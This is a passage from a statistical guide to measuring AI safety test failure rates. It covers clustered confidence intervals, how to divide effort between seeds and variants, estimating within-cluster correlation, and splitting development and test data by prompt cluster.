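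The standard error is itself an estimate and varies from one test to the next. When it happens to be small, the interval is likely to miss the true rate, so analysts replace the multiplier 1.96 with a larger one from the *t* distribution with *J* − 1 degrees of freedom.

The third reason is specific to rare failures. Suppose 8 out of every 60 seeds in a large pool have failures, as in the older model's test. A small sample may contain none of those seeds. The estimated failure rate and its standard error are then both zero, and multiplying the standard error by any factor still gives zero.

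| Seeds in the test | Multiplier from the *t* distribution | Chance of no failing seed |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 2.00 | under 0.1% |
| 20 | 2.09 | 6% |
| 10 | 2.26 | 24% |
| 5 | 2.78 | 49% |
| 2 | 12.7 | 75% |

With ten seeds, a nominal 95% interval could therefore contain the true rate in at most 76% of tests. More often the sample includes one or two failing seeds but misses the worst ones, which makes both the estimated rate and its standard error too low.

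The cluster bootstrap has the same weakness. A program draws *J* clusters at random with replacement from the *J* in the test, computes the failure rate and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the rates form the interval. Because the program can only redraw clusters already in the test, it cannot allow for kinds of failure that the sample missed. If no cluster failed, every redrawn test has a rate of zero. Qiu's bootstrap intervals over ten templates of GSM-Symbolic contained the true score only 85% of the time, even though failures were common.

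### The simulation by Bowyer and colleagues

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated tests with few items and known true rates to measure how often different intervals contain the true rate. With 100 independent questions, the usual 95% interval contained it 92.5% of the time, and less often with fewer questions.

For clustered questions, Bowyer and colleagues used the beta-binomial model. Each simulated test had an overall success rate, drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, and a value of *d* from a gamma distribution with mean 1. Since ρ = 1/(1 + *d*), half of the tests had a ρ above 0.59. Each cluster had its own success rate and five questions. They ran the simulation with 2, 6, 20 and 60 clusters, using 100 overall success rates and 200 tests for each.

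They compared intervals that ignored the clusters with intervals that allowed for them. The first group included the usual interval, the bootstrap, the Clopper-Pearson interval and the Wilson interval, which works well when there are few independent items. The second group consisted of the clustered standard error, the cluster bootstrap and a Bayesian interval based on the beta-binomial model. Only the clustered Bayesian interval had the right coverage at all four sizes.

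This result is weaker evidence for the Bayesian interval than it appears, because the simulated success rates and values of *d* came from the same distributions that the interval used as its priors. A prior describes which values are plausible before the data arrive. Averaged over tests simulated this way, a correctly computed Bayesian interval has the right coverage by construction. The design did not disadvantage the clustered standard error or the cluster bootstrap in the same way, so the simulation does show that their intervals are too narrow in small tests.

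Bowyer and colleagues also tried other distributions for the true success rate while leaving the priors unchanged. The Bayesian intervals generally covered the true rate at least as often as the usual intervals did. But in the checks on clustered questions, the average success rates were one-sixth, one-half and five-sixths. A safety test with a failure rate of 1% is far from all of these, and intervals for very low rates depend more on the prior.

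### Remedies and where they stop working

For a simple failure rate, the easiest remedy is to apply the factor *J*/(*J* − 1) and the *t* multiplier. For the older model, this changes the clustered interval only slightly, from 0.7%–7.3% to 0.6%–7.4%. This correction works best when the clusters are similar in size and failures are common. MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022), in *Cluster-Robust Inference*, a guide for economists, warn that such intervals are often still too narrow. They add that no number of clusters is always enough, since even 200 may be too few in unfavourable cases, although 20 may be enough in favourable ones.

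The size of the largest cluster often makes a case unfavourable. MacKinnon and colleagues describe a simulation in which one of 201 clusters held half the observations. Tests that should have rejected a true hypothesis 5% of the time rejected it almost 50% of the time, and adding clusters made the problem worse. The medical complaints in *KinyaMed* have the same imbalance with far fewer clusters, since one of nine sentences supplies half the rows.

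**CR2**, which MacKinnon and colleagues call CV2, is designed for this problem. A large cluster pulls the overall rate towards its own rate, so its deviation looks smaller than it should. For a simple average, CR2 divides each cluster's squared deviation by 1 minus that cluster's share of the items. This doubles the squared deviation of a cluster with half the items. A stronger version, CV3, divides by the square of the same quantity, which quadruples that cluster's squared deviation, and then multiplies the total across clusters by (*J* − 1)/*J*. When all clusters are equal in size, as in the invented set, both corrections reduce to the factor *J*/(*J* − 1), so neither improves on using that factor alone.

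CR2 is usually used with its own estimate of the degrees of freedom for the *t* multiplier. *Small sample methods for cluster-robust variance estimation and hypothesis testing* (2016) reports that these can be much lower than the number of clusters, and that in its examples they affected the results more than the correction to the variance did. It recommends always reporting the degrees of freedom, because a low figure means the standard error is imprecise. When one or two clusters dominate the data, even a corrected variance is very unreliable. In one case where a single cluster held about 53% of the observations, tests based on CV2 and CV3 both rejected true hypotheses too often, although the problem was much smaller with CV3.

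**The wild cluster bootstrap** tests one candidate failure rate at a time. It computes each item's deviation from the candidate rate, then flips the signs of all the deviations in randomly chosen clusters. It repeats this many times and checks how often the artificial results are at least as extreme as the real one. The interval contains the candidate rates that the test does not reject. MacKinnon and colleagues recommend the method as a routine check on clustered standard errors.

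The sign-flip test needs enough clusters for the flips to produce different results. Five clusters give 32 combinations of signs, which come in mirror-image pairs, so the smallest possible *p*-value is 1/16 and the test can never reject any rate at the 5% level. Flipping signs also treats deviations above and below the candidate rate as equally likely, which describes rare failures poorly. In a run with no failures, the observed standard error is zero, so the test rejects every rate above zero and the interval again has no width.

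Comparisons between parts of a test set are also difficult when one part contains few clusters. Suppose only two of the 60 seeds mention a child, and an analyst wants to know whether the model fails more often on those. Economists call this having few treated clusters, and *Fast and Reliable Jackknife and Bootstrap Methods for Cluster-Robust Inference* (2023) lists it as a difficult case, along with very large clusters. If only one seed mentions a child, the ordinary clustered standard error can be too small by a factor of five or more, according to MacKinnon and colleagues. The wild cluster bootstrap is also unreliable when very few clusters are treated, according to *Cluster-Robust Inference in Small Samples Using Bias Corrections* (2026).

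**Hierarchical Bayesian models**, such as the one Bowyer and colleagues used, estimate the overall rate and the spread between clusters together. Their intervals are sensible for a clean run, never go below zero and allow for uncertainty about ρ. But with few clusters or few failures, the intervals depend mostly on the prior. With Bowyer and colleagues' priors, the 95% upper limit for the newer model is just under 3%, about the same as assuming ρ = 0.8. Those priors put half their weight on ρ above 0.59, and a clean run shifts more weight to high values because clustering makes clean runs more likely. An analyst with good reason to expect ρ near 0.4 would use a different prior and get a limit closer to 1.2%.

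The Wilson interval is a useful compromise when there are some failures. It calculates the standard error at each candidate rate, whereas the usual interval calculates it only at the observed rate. Its formula accepts a fractional sample size, although the result is still an approximation. With an effective size of 136, the interval for the older model is 1.8% to 8.7%. Both ends are higher than those of the interval from the *t* multiplier, which suits a rate that cannot be below zero but can easily be higher than one test suggests. A developer who had promised a failure rate below 8% could cite the interval from the *t* multiplier as support, but not the Wilson interval.

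With very few clusters, no calculation on the test results alone is adequate. Qiu points out that the usual remedies all rely on the clusters in the sample, so they cannot provide information about sources the sample leaves out. The analyst then has to take ρ from elsewhere, as with a clean run, or write more seeds.

### What to report

Readers can repeat most of these calculations if the report gives the counts behind them. The table gives the necessary entries for both models.

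| Line | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Rows | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Distinct renderings | 900 | 900 |
| Clusters | 60, grouped by seed | 60, grouped by seed |
| Largest cluster | 15 renderings (1.7%) | 15 renderings (1.7%) |
| Failing renderings per cluster | 10, 9, 6, 4, 3, 2, 1, 1; none in the other 52 | none in any |
| Failure rate | 4.0% | 0% |
| ρ and its source | 0.40, estimated from this run | 0.40, borrowed from the older model |
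| 95% interval, renderings treated as independent | 2.7% to 5.3% | at most 0.33% |
| 95% interval, clustered by seed | 0.6% to 7.4% (*t* multiplier, 59 degrees of freedom) | at most 1.2% (beta-binomial); at most 4.9% whatever ρ is |

The most valuable line is the number of failures in each cluster. A reader can use these counts to recompute ρ, the clustered standard error and the effect of leaving out the worst seed, but can't get any of these from the failure rate alone. The counts take up little space because most clusters usually have no failures.

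Both the ordinary interval and the one that accounts for clustering belong in the report, because comparing them shows how much the clustering matters. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of failures and vulnerabilities of AI agents, reports both. Of the 336 records in its main group, 81 (24%) involved actual harm. The ordinary 95% interval is 20% to 29%. Resampling by the website where each record first appeared widens the interval to 15% to 38%, because records from the same site tend to be alike.

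Kaur proposes a longer template for tests that find no failures. Besides the counts and both bounds, it includes the threat model, the smallest effect the test could detect, and a positive control, which is the rate at which the test elicits harm from a reference model known to be capable of it. Finding no failures means little if the test could not have made any model fail. The template also requires a definition of what counts as one trial. When a human attacker adapts each prompt to the previous answer, the whole campaign is one trial, even if it contains a hundred prompts.

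The template needs separate lines for the number of clusters and the size of the largest cluster to suit templated sets. Its formula for the effective sample size uses the number of answers generated per prompt, although Kaur's discussion of clustering uses the size of a family of related prompts. Without the added lines, a tester who followed the template literally on the invented set would enter one answer per prompt and get an effective size equal to the full count.

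Developers have so far published little of this information. Kaur's preliminary audit covers nine documents from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, dated between 2023 and May 2025. Only one result in the nine documents came with exact counts of both harmful outcomes and trials. None described how the items depended on one another, so readers could not have computed a clustered interval from any of them. The audit does not cover system cards from 2026.

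## Choosing between more seeds and more variants

A tester who needs a narrower interval can write more seeds or make more variants of the existing ones. Running all 32 renderings of every seed in the invented set, instead of 15, would add 1,020 renderings and lower the standard error for the older model from 1.68 to 1.64 points. Adding 15 new seeds with 15 variants each would add only 225 renderings and lower the standard error to 1.50 points. But a new seed costs more to write than a new variant, so the best mix depends on the cost of each as well as on ρ.

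### The allocation formula

With *J* seeds and *m* variants of each, the variance from the design effect can be rearranged as

variance = *v* × ( ρ/*J* + (1 − ρ)/(*Jm*) ).

The first term comes from the choice of seeds, and only more seeds can reduce it. The second comes from the choice of wordings.

Suppose each seed costs *S* to write and check, and each variant costs *V* to make, run and grade. A budget *B* then pays for *J* = *B*/(*S* + *mV*) seeds. Substituting this for *J* gives

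variance = (*v*/*B*) × (*S* + *mV*) × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/*m*).

Multiplying out the brackets produces four terms. Two of them, *S*ρ and *V*(1 − ρ), do not contain *m*. Of the others, *mV*ρ grows with *m* and *S*(1 − ρ)/*m* shrinks. Their product is the same for every *m*, and two positive numbers with a fixed product have the smallest sum when they are equal. Setting them equal gives the best number of variants:

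*m* = √( (*S*/*V*) × (1 − ρ)/ρ ).

The formula for the number of variants per seed does not include the budget, so a tester with more money should write more seeds and keep that number the same. The formula comes from medical and educational trials that assign whole clinics or schools to a treatment. *Optimal allocation of subjects in a cluster randomized trial* (2018) cites versions of it going back to 1997.

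If a seed costs 50 times as much as a variant, the best number is √(50 × 0.6/0.4) = 8.7, or about 9, at ρ = 0.4. At ρ = 0.74 it is about 4. At those prices the invented set cost as much as 60 × (50 + 15) = 3,900 variants. The same money could have bought:

| Variants per seed | Seeds | Effective sample size at ρ = 0.4 | Effective sample size at ρ = 0.74 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76 | 76 | 76 |
| 2 | 75 | 107 | 86 |
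| 4 | 72 | 131 | 89 |
| 9 | 66 | 141 | 86 |
| 15 | 60 | 136 | 79 |
| 32 | 47 | 112 | 63 |

A second variant of each seed is well worth adding at either value of ρ, because it means giving up only one seed in total. Near the best number of variants, the exact choice hardly matters. At ρ = 0.4, anything from 4 to 15 variants per seed gives an effective sample size within 8% of the maximum.

*Employing multiple synchronous outcome samples per subject to improve study efficiency*, a medical paper on taking several measurements from each patient, found a similarly flat optimum. In its example study, each patient cost 60 and each measurement 10, and the total cost was lowest, at 8,400, with four measurements per patient. Three measurements would have cost 8,640 and five 8,580, but one would have cost 12,180.

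The best number of variants per seed depends on how much more work a seed takes than a variant. If a person has to check every paraphrase, a seed might take only ten times as much work as a variant, and the best number at ρ = 0.4 falls to 4. If the seeds already exist and the tester is only choosing which rows of a large set to run, an extra seed takes no work beyond running its variant, so one variant per seed is best.

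At temperatures above zero, a tester can also pay for repeated answers to the same text. If new wordings cost no more than repeated answers, they are better for supporting a claim about new requests, because they average out chance differences between wordings as well as between answers.

### Qiu's experiments

Qiu measured the effect of drawing a fixed number of test problems from fewer and fewer templates. A small mathematics model answered 20 versions of each of the 250 templates in GSM-Symbolic, 64 times per version. Qiu then simulated tests of 100 problems, using 16 of the 64 answers to each, and repeated every design 1,000 times with the same mix of difficulty. The true score was the model's average over the whole pool of problems.

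| Templates × problems from each | Standard deviation of the score | Ordinary 95% interval contained the true score | Template bootstrap contained it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.65 points | 99% | 98% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.88 points | 92% | 97% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.62 points | 69% | 93% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.24 points | 51% | 85% |

The ordinary interval was about 13.5 points wide in all four designs because its formula does not account for which template each problem came from. With ten templates, the interval missed the true score about half the time. Resampling whole templates helped, but it did not work properly with only ten.

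Qiu mainly wanted to know whether a tester could have predicted the loss of precision. Qiu used 15 of the 100 original questions behind the templates as a pilot and measured the actual spread on the other 85. The pilot questions had 40 templates, and Qiu took four problems from each. Qiu kept every version of a question on the same side of the split, which prevented a leak that had affected the first attempt. Over 20 random splits, the median pilot estimate of ρ was 0.74. The table compares the standard deviation of each design with that of the 100-template design, also as medians over the splits.

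| Design | Textbook prediction | Prediction allowing for finite pools | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 × 2 | 1.32 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 20 × 5 | 1.99 | 2.45 | 2.45 |
| 10 × 10 | 2.77 | 3.49 | 3.52 |

The textbook prediction, the square root of the design effect, was 13% to 21% too low. It assumes an unlimited supply of templates, but the 100-template test used 30 of the 40 hardest templates available. When a test uses three-quarters of a pool, the selection has less room to vary, so the score varies less than the textbook formula implies. In general, drawing *t* of *T* sources without replacement multiplies the variance due to the sources by 1 − *t*/*T*. Once Qiu included this factor, the median predictions were almost exact, although predictions for individual splits were off by up to 16%.

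The factor applies when a tester runs part of an existing benchmark to estimate the score on all of it. New requests don't come from a finite pool, so the factor doesn't apply to claims about them, and using all 60 seeds of the invented set still leaves uncertainty about the seeds that nobody wrote.

Qiu recommends computing the interval by multiplying the ordinary standard error by the textbook factor. With ten templates this gives 3.4 × 2.77 = 9.4 points, close to the measured 9.2. The widened intervals contained the true score 93% to 98% of the time in the three designs with repeated templates. These intervals do better than the bootstrap because the pilot provides information about templates outside the test.

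Drawing a test from only a few sources reduces its precision much less when ρ is low. In SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks from 12 repositories, Qiu estimated a ρ of about 0.04 from ten earlier AI systems. For a typical system, the score on 20 tasks from each of two repositories had a standard deviation of 9.0 points, compared with 7.1 for 40 tasks chosen at random. The two-repository test was about as precise as 26 random tasks. By contrast, at ρ = 0.74, a hundred problems from ten templates are only as precise as 13 independent ones.

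With five tasks from each of eight repositories, the score varied slightly less than with 40 random tasks. Only ten repositories have five or more tasks, so each draw of eight includes most of them and the mix changes little between draws. When all 40 tasks came from one repository, resampling repositories never produced an interval that contained the true score, because there was only one to resample.

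### Values of ρ in safety tests

Mathematics and coding problems may be a poor guide to safety tests, where the outcome depends on whether a model complies or refuses. Published values of ρ for safety tests are scarce. Some papers resample whole groups, as *Beyond Detection* (2026) does with its 20 families of social-engineering scenarios and *SameFact* does with its template families. This accounts for clustering in their confidence intervals but does not by itself produce a value of ρ that other testers can use.

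A reader can often estimate ρ from a clustered interval, as with *EU-Agent-Bench*. *BioDisclose* reports enough detail to do this for five models, each tested on 24 biomedical scenarios with 20 prompts per scenario. It counts an answer with detailed technical information as a failure.

| Model | Failure rate | Clustered 95% interval | Design effect | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9.2% | 3.1 to 16.7 | 6.9 | 0.31 |
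| GPT-5.6-Sol | 21.5% | 13.8 to 29.6 | 4.6 | 0.19 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.7% | 24.8 to 49.0 | 7.9 | 0.36 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49.2% | 43.3 to 54.6 | 1.6 | 0.03 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 64.0% | 54.6 to 73.1 | 4.6 | 0.19 |

These values are rough because each depends on only 24 scenarios, but the contrast between Gemini and DeepSeek is consistent with their failure rates, which varied more by subject area for Gemini and more by framing for DeepSeek. Gemini's failure rate ranged from 33% to 38% across four framings and from 18% to 60% across subject areas. DeepSeek's ranged from 19% for role-play to 68% for requests split into steps, but only from 39% to 56% across subject areas.

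At a price ratio of 50, the best number of variants per scenario would be about 9 for Gemini and about 40 for DeepSeek. A tester who plans to run both models has to choose a number in between, but this raises the variance only modestly because the optimum is flat. With 20 variants per scenario, the variance would be about 8% above the minimum for Gemini and 12% above it for DeepSeek.

The other available figures are higher, including the 0.6 to 0.9 from *EU-Agent-Bench*. *ClawsBench* (2026), a test of office agents that includes safety tasks, reports 0.48 from a pilot, but that figure is for repeated attempts at the same task. Outside safety, *DiagnosticIQ* (2026) tested 30 models on questions about industrial maintenance, with about 45 questions made from each rule. For every model, ρ was between 0.87 and 0.91, and the set was equivalent to only about 130 independent questions. *Sample size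 calculations for pilot cluster-randomised controlled trial* reports that values in medical trials are often below 0.03, so defaults from that field would be far too low for most templated sets.

### Estimating ρ before the run

Like the bound for the newer model, ρ can come from earlier models' results or from a pilot. Qiu found that on SWE-bench, results from three earlier systems predicted how much a typical new system's score would vary nearly as well as results from ten.

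If a pilot is necessary, Miller advises drawing whole clusters for it, because one variant from each of many seeds cannot be used to measure similarity within a seed. The number of seeds in the pilot matters most. When Qiu used only six questions in the GSM-Symbolic pilot, the middle 90% of errors in the predicted ratio for ten templates ran from −38% to +20%. With 15 questions they ran from −11% to +16%, and 24 questions did little better. The 15-question pilot took 2,560 model calls, more than the 1,600 of a full 100-problem test, so a pilot is worth running only if the tester will reuse the result.

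Medical researchers have the same difficulty. In *How big should the pilot study for my cluster randomised trial be?*, Eldridge, Costelloe and colleagues (2015) concluded from simulations that pilots will usually be too small to estimate ρ precisely enough. The average pilot has eight clusters, according to *Sample size determination for external pilot cluster randomised trials*.

Rare failures make pilots of safety tests even less informative. If failing seeds are as rare as they were for the older model, even a pilot of 15 seeds has a 12% chance of including no failing seeds, which leaves ρ undefined.

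An imprecise estimate of ρ does little harm when choosing *m*. A tester who plans for ρ = 0.4 and makes nine variants per seed loses only 4% of the achievable effective size if ρ turns out to be 0.74. The number of seeds needed depends far more on ρ. With a 4% failure rate and nine variants per seed, a tester needs about 180 seeds for a standard error of one percentage point at ρ = 0.4, and about 295 at ρ = 0.74. Lewis and Julious, in *Sample sizes for cluster-randomised trials with continuous outcomes*, likewise warn that uncertainty about ρ can greatly affect a trial's planned size, and therefore its chance of detecting an effect.

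One solution is to write the seeds in batches and re-estimate ρ after each batch to decide how many more to write. Trial statisticians call this an internal pilot. *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials* notes that nobody knows how early such an estimate becomes stable, so the first batch should not be too small.

### Measuring consistency across wordings

The allocation formula minimises the variance of an overall failure rate. A tester may instead want to know whether a model that refuses a request will still refuse it when it is reworded, which requires many variants of the same seed.

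The wording of a request can determine whether it is refused. *Understanding AI Provider Recommendations in Local Service Markets* (2026) asked for recommendations of doctors, nursing homes and other services in several phrasings. The phrasing that asked for a list was never refused, while two others, which asked for advice or about trust, were refused 64% to 84% of the time for doctors and nursing homes. A test with a single phrasing could have put the refusal rate for doctors at zero or at well over half, when the average over all phrasings was 31%.

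A natural summary is the share of seeds with any failing variant. For the older model it is 8 of 60, or 13.3%, compared with a failure rate of 4.0%. But this share depends on how many variants the tester tries. If a seed has *k* failing renderings among 15, the chance that *m* of them chosen at random include no failure is the number of ways to choose *m* from the 15 − *k* passing ones, divided by the number of ways to choose *m* from all 15. Applying this to each seed gives the following averages:

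| Variants tried per seed | Failure rate | Failing seeds found | Share of seeds with any failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0% | 2.4 | 4.0% |
| 2 | 4.0% | 3.8 | 6.3% |
| 5 | 4.0% | 5.8 | 9.6% |
| 10 | 4.0% | 7.2 | 12.0% |
| 15 | 4.0% | 8.0 | 13.3% |

The share of seeds with at least one failure can only rise as the tester adds variants, because a passing variant never cancels an earlier failure. A seed that fails on a fraction *f* of possible wordings has a 1 − (1 − *f*)ᵐ chance of failing at least once across *m* variants. For any *f* above zero, this chance approaches 100% as *m* grows. Two tests with different numbers of variants are therefore not directly comparable on this measure, but an analyst can compare them by calculating the expected share for the smaller number of variants, as in the table.

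The interval is simple to compute because each seed contributes one yes-or-no result. For 8 of 60 seeds, the Wilson interval is 6.9% to 24.2%, and it applies to new seeds with 15 variants each. Clustering becomes a problem again if the tester samples several answers per rendering and counts the renderings that fail at least once. Qiu studied the equivalent measure in mathematics, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts is right. Qiu widened the intervals using a pilot estimate of ρ, but with ten templates they still contained the true value only 76% of the time.

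A second summary shows how often each seed fails, not just whether it does. Chen, Davidson and Lake (2025), in *SAGE-Eval*, tested whether models warn users about 104 safety facts, for example that melon balls can choke a toddler, with many questions for each fact. Their safety curve, as *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) defines it, gives the share of facts on which the model passes at least a chosen proportion of the questions. For the older model in the invented set, the curve includes these points:

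| Renderings passed, at least | Seeds | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 58 | 96.7% |
| 80% | 56 | 93.3% |
| 90% | 54 | 90.0% |
| 100% | 52 | 86.7% |

The last line is the share of seeds with no failures, so it falls as the tester adds variants. The other lines stabilize as the estimate of each seed's pass rate becomes more precise.

An analyst can measure the spread within seeds by calculating how often two renderings of the same seed get different verdicts. Among the eight seeds with failures, 35% of pairs disagree, so the model's behaviour on those requests depends heavily on the wording. Across all 60 seeds, only 4.6% of pairs disagree, partly because failures are rare. Even independent renderings with a 4% failure rate would disagree only 7.7% of the time. The observed rate is about 40% lower than that, and this reduction is ρ.

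Finding rare failures takes more variants than the allocation formula gives. For a seed that fails on one wording in ten, nine variants have a 61% chance of including a failure, and it takes 29 to reach 95%.

*AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) proposes running a few variants of every question, estimating the standard deviation of each question's results, and dividing the remaining variants among the questions in proportion to those estimates. This makes the average over a fixed set of questions as precise as possible, but it can miss rare failures. In the invented set, a seed with one failing rendering out of 15 has an 80% chance of passing all of its first three variants. Its estimated standard deviation would then be zero, and it would get no more variants.

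Testing a random subset of seeds in depth avoids this problem. At a price ratio of 50, the budget of 3,900 would pay for nine variants of each of the 60 seeds and 21 more variants of each of 12 randomly chosen seeds, with a little left over. The analyst should weight every seed equally in the overall failure rate so that those 12 do not count for more than the rest.

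## Splitting development and test data by cluster

A failure rate supports a claim about new requests only if the developers have not already worked on reworded versions of the test requests. The usual way to hold back test data is to shuffle the rows and set some aside. In a templated set, this leaves variants of almost every test item in the development data.

### Why a random row split fails

Suppose a program sends each row to development with probability *f*, independently of the other rows. A test row from a cluster of *m* has *m* − 1 relatives, and each of them stays out of development with probability 1 − *f*. The chance that at least one relative ends up in development is therefore

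leakage probability = 1 − (1 − *f*)^(*m* − 1).

| Cluster size | 10% in development | 20% in development | 50% in development |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 20% | 50% |
| 5 | 34% | 59% | 94% |
| 15 | 77% | 96% | over 99.9% |
| 32 | 96% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The formula is slightly off when a program picks a fixed number of rows. If exactly 90 of the 900 renderings in the invented set go to development, the probability is 77.4% instead of 77.1%. To keep that probability below 5%, the development split could contain at most three renderings.

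Removing exact repeats before splitting prevents only a small part of the leakage. With 20% of the invented file's rows in development, about 11% of the test rows would have an identical copy in development. Deduplication brings that to zero, but 96% of the remaining test renderings would still share a cluster with a rendering in development.

Even small clusters leak across a random split when most of the data goes to development. Chakravorty (2026), in *Small Is Enough*, trained small models to turn machine-edited text back into one author's prose. Three language models paraphrased each of 487 paragraphs from the author's papers, so each paragraph was the target text for three pairs. Training used 85% of the data. If the pairs had been split at random, 98% of the test pairs would have had another pair with the same target in training. Chakravorty split by paragraph instead, with 414 paragraphs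 (1,242 pairs) for training and 73 (219 pairs) for the test.

In *Do Encoders Suffice?*, Jeon, Medler and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to recognise harmful answers from AI models. Sixteen models had answered the same 9,968 questions under several attack techniques, producing 563,216 question-and-answer pairs. Each question therefore formed a cluster of 57 pairs on average. With a row-level split, the same question could appear in both the development and test data. A classifier could then recognise a question that had already drawn a harmful answer from another model and predict harm without judging the new answer.

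### What gains from a relative in development

Leakage can inflate the score of a trained safety classifier the most, because the classifier can memorise. For the invented set, a crude rule could flag a rendering if any of its relatives in development failed. With all the other renderings in development, this rule would catch 34 of the 36 failures and wrongly flag 84 of the 864 passes. It uses no information about what makes an answer unsafe, and it would never flag a rendering from a new seed.

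A tuned threshold can fit particular seeds, even though it is a single number and cannot memorise them. Suppose a developer raises a classifier's threshold until only 2% of harmless requests in the development set trigger it. If most false alarms came from a few seeds with alarming words, such as a question about killing a process on a computer, the threshold will end up just above those seeds' scores. Test rows from the same seeds will also score just below it, so the test set will show a false alarm rate near 2% even if the rate on new seeds is higher.

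Choosing a system prompt can produce just as large a gain. The two worst seeds in the invented set account for 19 of the 36 failures. A developer who sees a few renderings of these seeds could add two sentences to the system prompt that address only those requests. If this eliminates the failures from both seeds, the failure rate over all renderings falls from 4.0% to 1.9%, although the rate on new requests may not have changed.

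If nobody trains, tunes or chooses anything with the data, the analyst needs no development split and can use all 60 seeds for the test.

### The procedure

1. Cluster the whole pool before splitting anything, and include any older development data. Clustering each part separately cannot reveal a link between the two.
2. Put every cluster that contains an item the developers have already used into development.
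3. For each remaining cluster, record its number of renderings, its harm category and its labels, such as how many of its requests are harmful and how many are harmless.
4. Set a target size for each part within each category.
5. Within each category, shuffle the clusters and then sort them from largest to smallest. Put each whole cluster in turn into the part that is furthest below its target.
6. Compare the categories and labels across the parts, and swap clusters of similar size if the balance is poor.
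7. Save the list of clusters and their parts, compute its SHA-256 hash and record the hash before anyone runs a model.
8. Put every later variant into the same part as its seed. If a new item links a development cluster to a test cluster, leave it out. Never move a cluster from development to test.

For example, suppose seven clusters have 40, 20, 15, 10, 8, 4 and 3 renderings, and the targets are 75 renderings for development and 25 for test. Each cluster, starting with the largest, goes to the part that is further below its target. The 40 and the 20 go to development, which is then 15 short, while test is still 25 short. The 15 therefore goes to test, the 10 to development, the 8 to test, the 4 to development and the 3 to test. This gives 74 renderings for development and 26 for test. Starting with the smallest cluster would have given 60 and 40, because the cluster of 40 would have come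 last, when neither part had room for it.

This order tends to put the largest clusters in the larger part. In the example, no test cluster has more than 15 renderings. If the model does unusually well or badly on heavily expanded seeds, the test will misrepresent them. An analyst can avoid this by sorting the clusters into a few size bands and drawing at random within each band. When all clusters are the same size, as in the invented set, the shuffle already makes the assignment random.

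The hash can show that the assignment has not changed, but not who has read the test items. In *Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy*, Lee (2026) tested AI agents that answer business questions from a database. The main agent used a handwritten list of synonyms. Before the final run, Lee found that five phrases in the list matched 16 test tasks and no development or validation tasks, so they could only have come from the test. Lee deleted them but still describes the test as previously exposed, because deleting phrases does not undo design decisions made with the same knowledge.

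### Balancing the parts

StratifiedGroupKFold, in the Python library scikit-learn, automates much of the work of splitting by cluster. The analyst supplies a label and a cluster number for each row and chooses how many parts, or folds, to make. The program counts the labels in each cluster and starts with the clusters whose counts are most uneven, usually large clusters dominated by one label. It puts each cluster in the fold that leaves the labels most evenly spread across folds, and breaks ties in favour of the fold with fewer rows. For a 70/30 split, the analyst can make ten folds and use three for the test.

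The tool balances only one label. To balance harm category and harmfulness together, the analyst has to combine them into a single label such as "fraud, harmful". It also balances rows, so two folds with the same number of rows may contain very different numbers of clusters.

How well it prevents leakage depends on the cluster numbers it is given. Jeon and colleagues used it with five folds, with the question as the cluster and the majority verdict of seven safety judges as the label. They grouped rows by the exact text of the question, but their corpus includes AdvBench, which contains many near-copies that could fall on different sides of the split. Clustering the questions by similarity first would have prevented this.

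No method can balance a category across development, validation and test sets if the category has fewer clusters than there are sets. Lee's benchmark has 400 tasks, split 240/80/80 into these three sets, with each family of templates kept in one set. The 16 ambiguous tasks in the test set come from two families, and in both the question uses a term that the database leaves undefined. Every family in which a term could mean either of two defined quantities went to development or validation, so the test set never exercised the agent's main way of detecting ambiguity.

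A table of families by category and part would have shown the gap before the freeze. Lee was right not to redraw the split afterwards, because anyone who can redraw a split after studying it can choose a favourable one. It is better to write more families beforehand for a category that has few, or to state that the test does not cover it.

The test split has only ten families, which also limits the main result. The agent beat a larger model by 23.7 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 11.2 to 37.5 points when Lee resampled tasks and −12.5 to 56.2 points when Lee resampled whole families. The family-level interval is unreliable with only ten clusters, but it does show that the task-level interval is too narrow.

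A very large cluster makes the data hard to split evenly. Half of the rows in the Kinyarwanda medical set come from one sentence, so five equal folds are impossible, and results on whichever part receives that sentence mostly reflect it. An analyst can keep only a random subset of the sentence's renderings before splitting, which discards little information when outcomes within the cluster are similar.

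### Eighteen test seeds

Suppose the tester puts 18 of the 60 invented seeds into the test and gives the other 42 to the developers. The test then has 270 renderings and, with the design effect of 6.6, an effective sample size of about 41. At a failure rate of 4%, the standard error is 3.1 percentage points, compared with 1.7 for the whole set.

The result also depends on which failing seeds end up in the test split. A random draw of 18 test seeds includes, on average, 2.4 of the older model's eight failing seeds. It misses both of the worst seeds 49% of the time and all eight failing seeds 4.6% of the time. If it missed all eight, the model would pass the whole test, but we could conclude only that its failure rate is below about 15%, using a bound that holds for any ρ.

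The tester could deliberately spread the older model's failing seeds across the two parts. This makes an unlucky draw less likely, but a newer model may fail on other seeds, and the test still has only 18 seeds.

Developers who train a classifier need many seeds, but those who only compare a few system prompts may need far fewer. Giving them 18 seeds and keeping 42 for testing would raise the test set's effective size to about 95 and lower the standard error to 2.0 points.

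### Repeated grouped cross-validation

Grouped cross-validation makes better use of a small number of seeds. The analyst divides the 60 seeds into five folds of 12, develops a system on four folds, tests it on the fifth, and repeats this until every fold has been the test fold once. Every seed then contributes to the result, and no system is tested on prompts from a seed used to develop it. Repeating the whole process with new random folds and averaging the results reduces the effect of any one division.

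Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, used this method on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers try to take over AI agents with hidden instructions. They divided 2,686 recorded runs into five folds by user task and repeated the division five times. They recomputed each detector's alarm threshold from the training folds every time, because test tasks would have influenced a threshold computed once from all the data.

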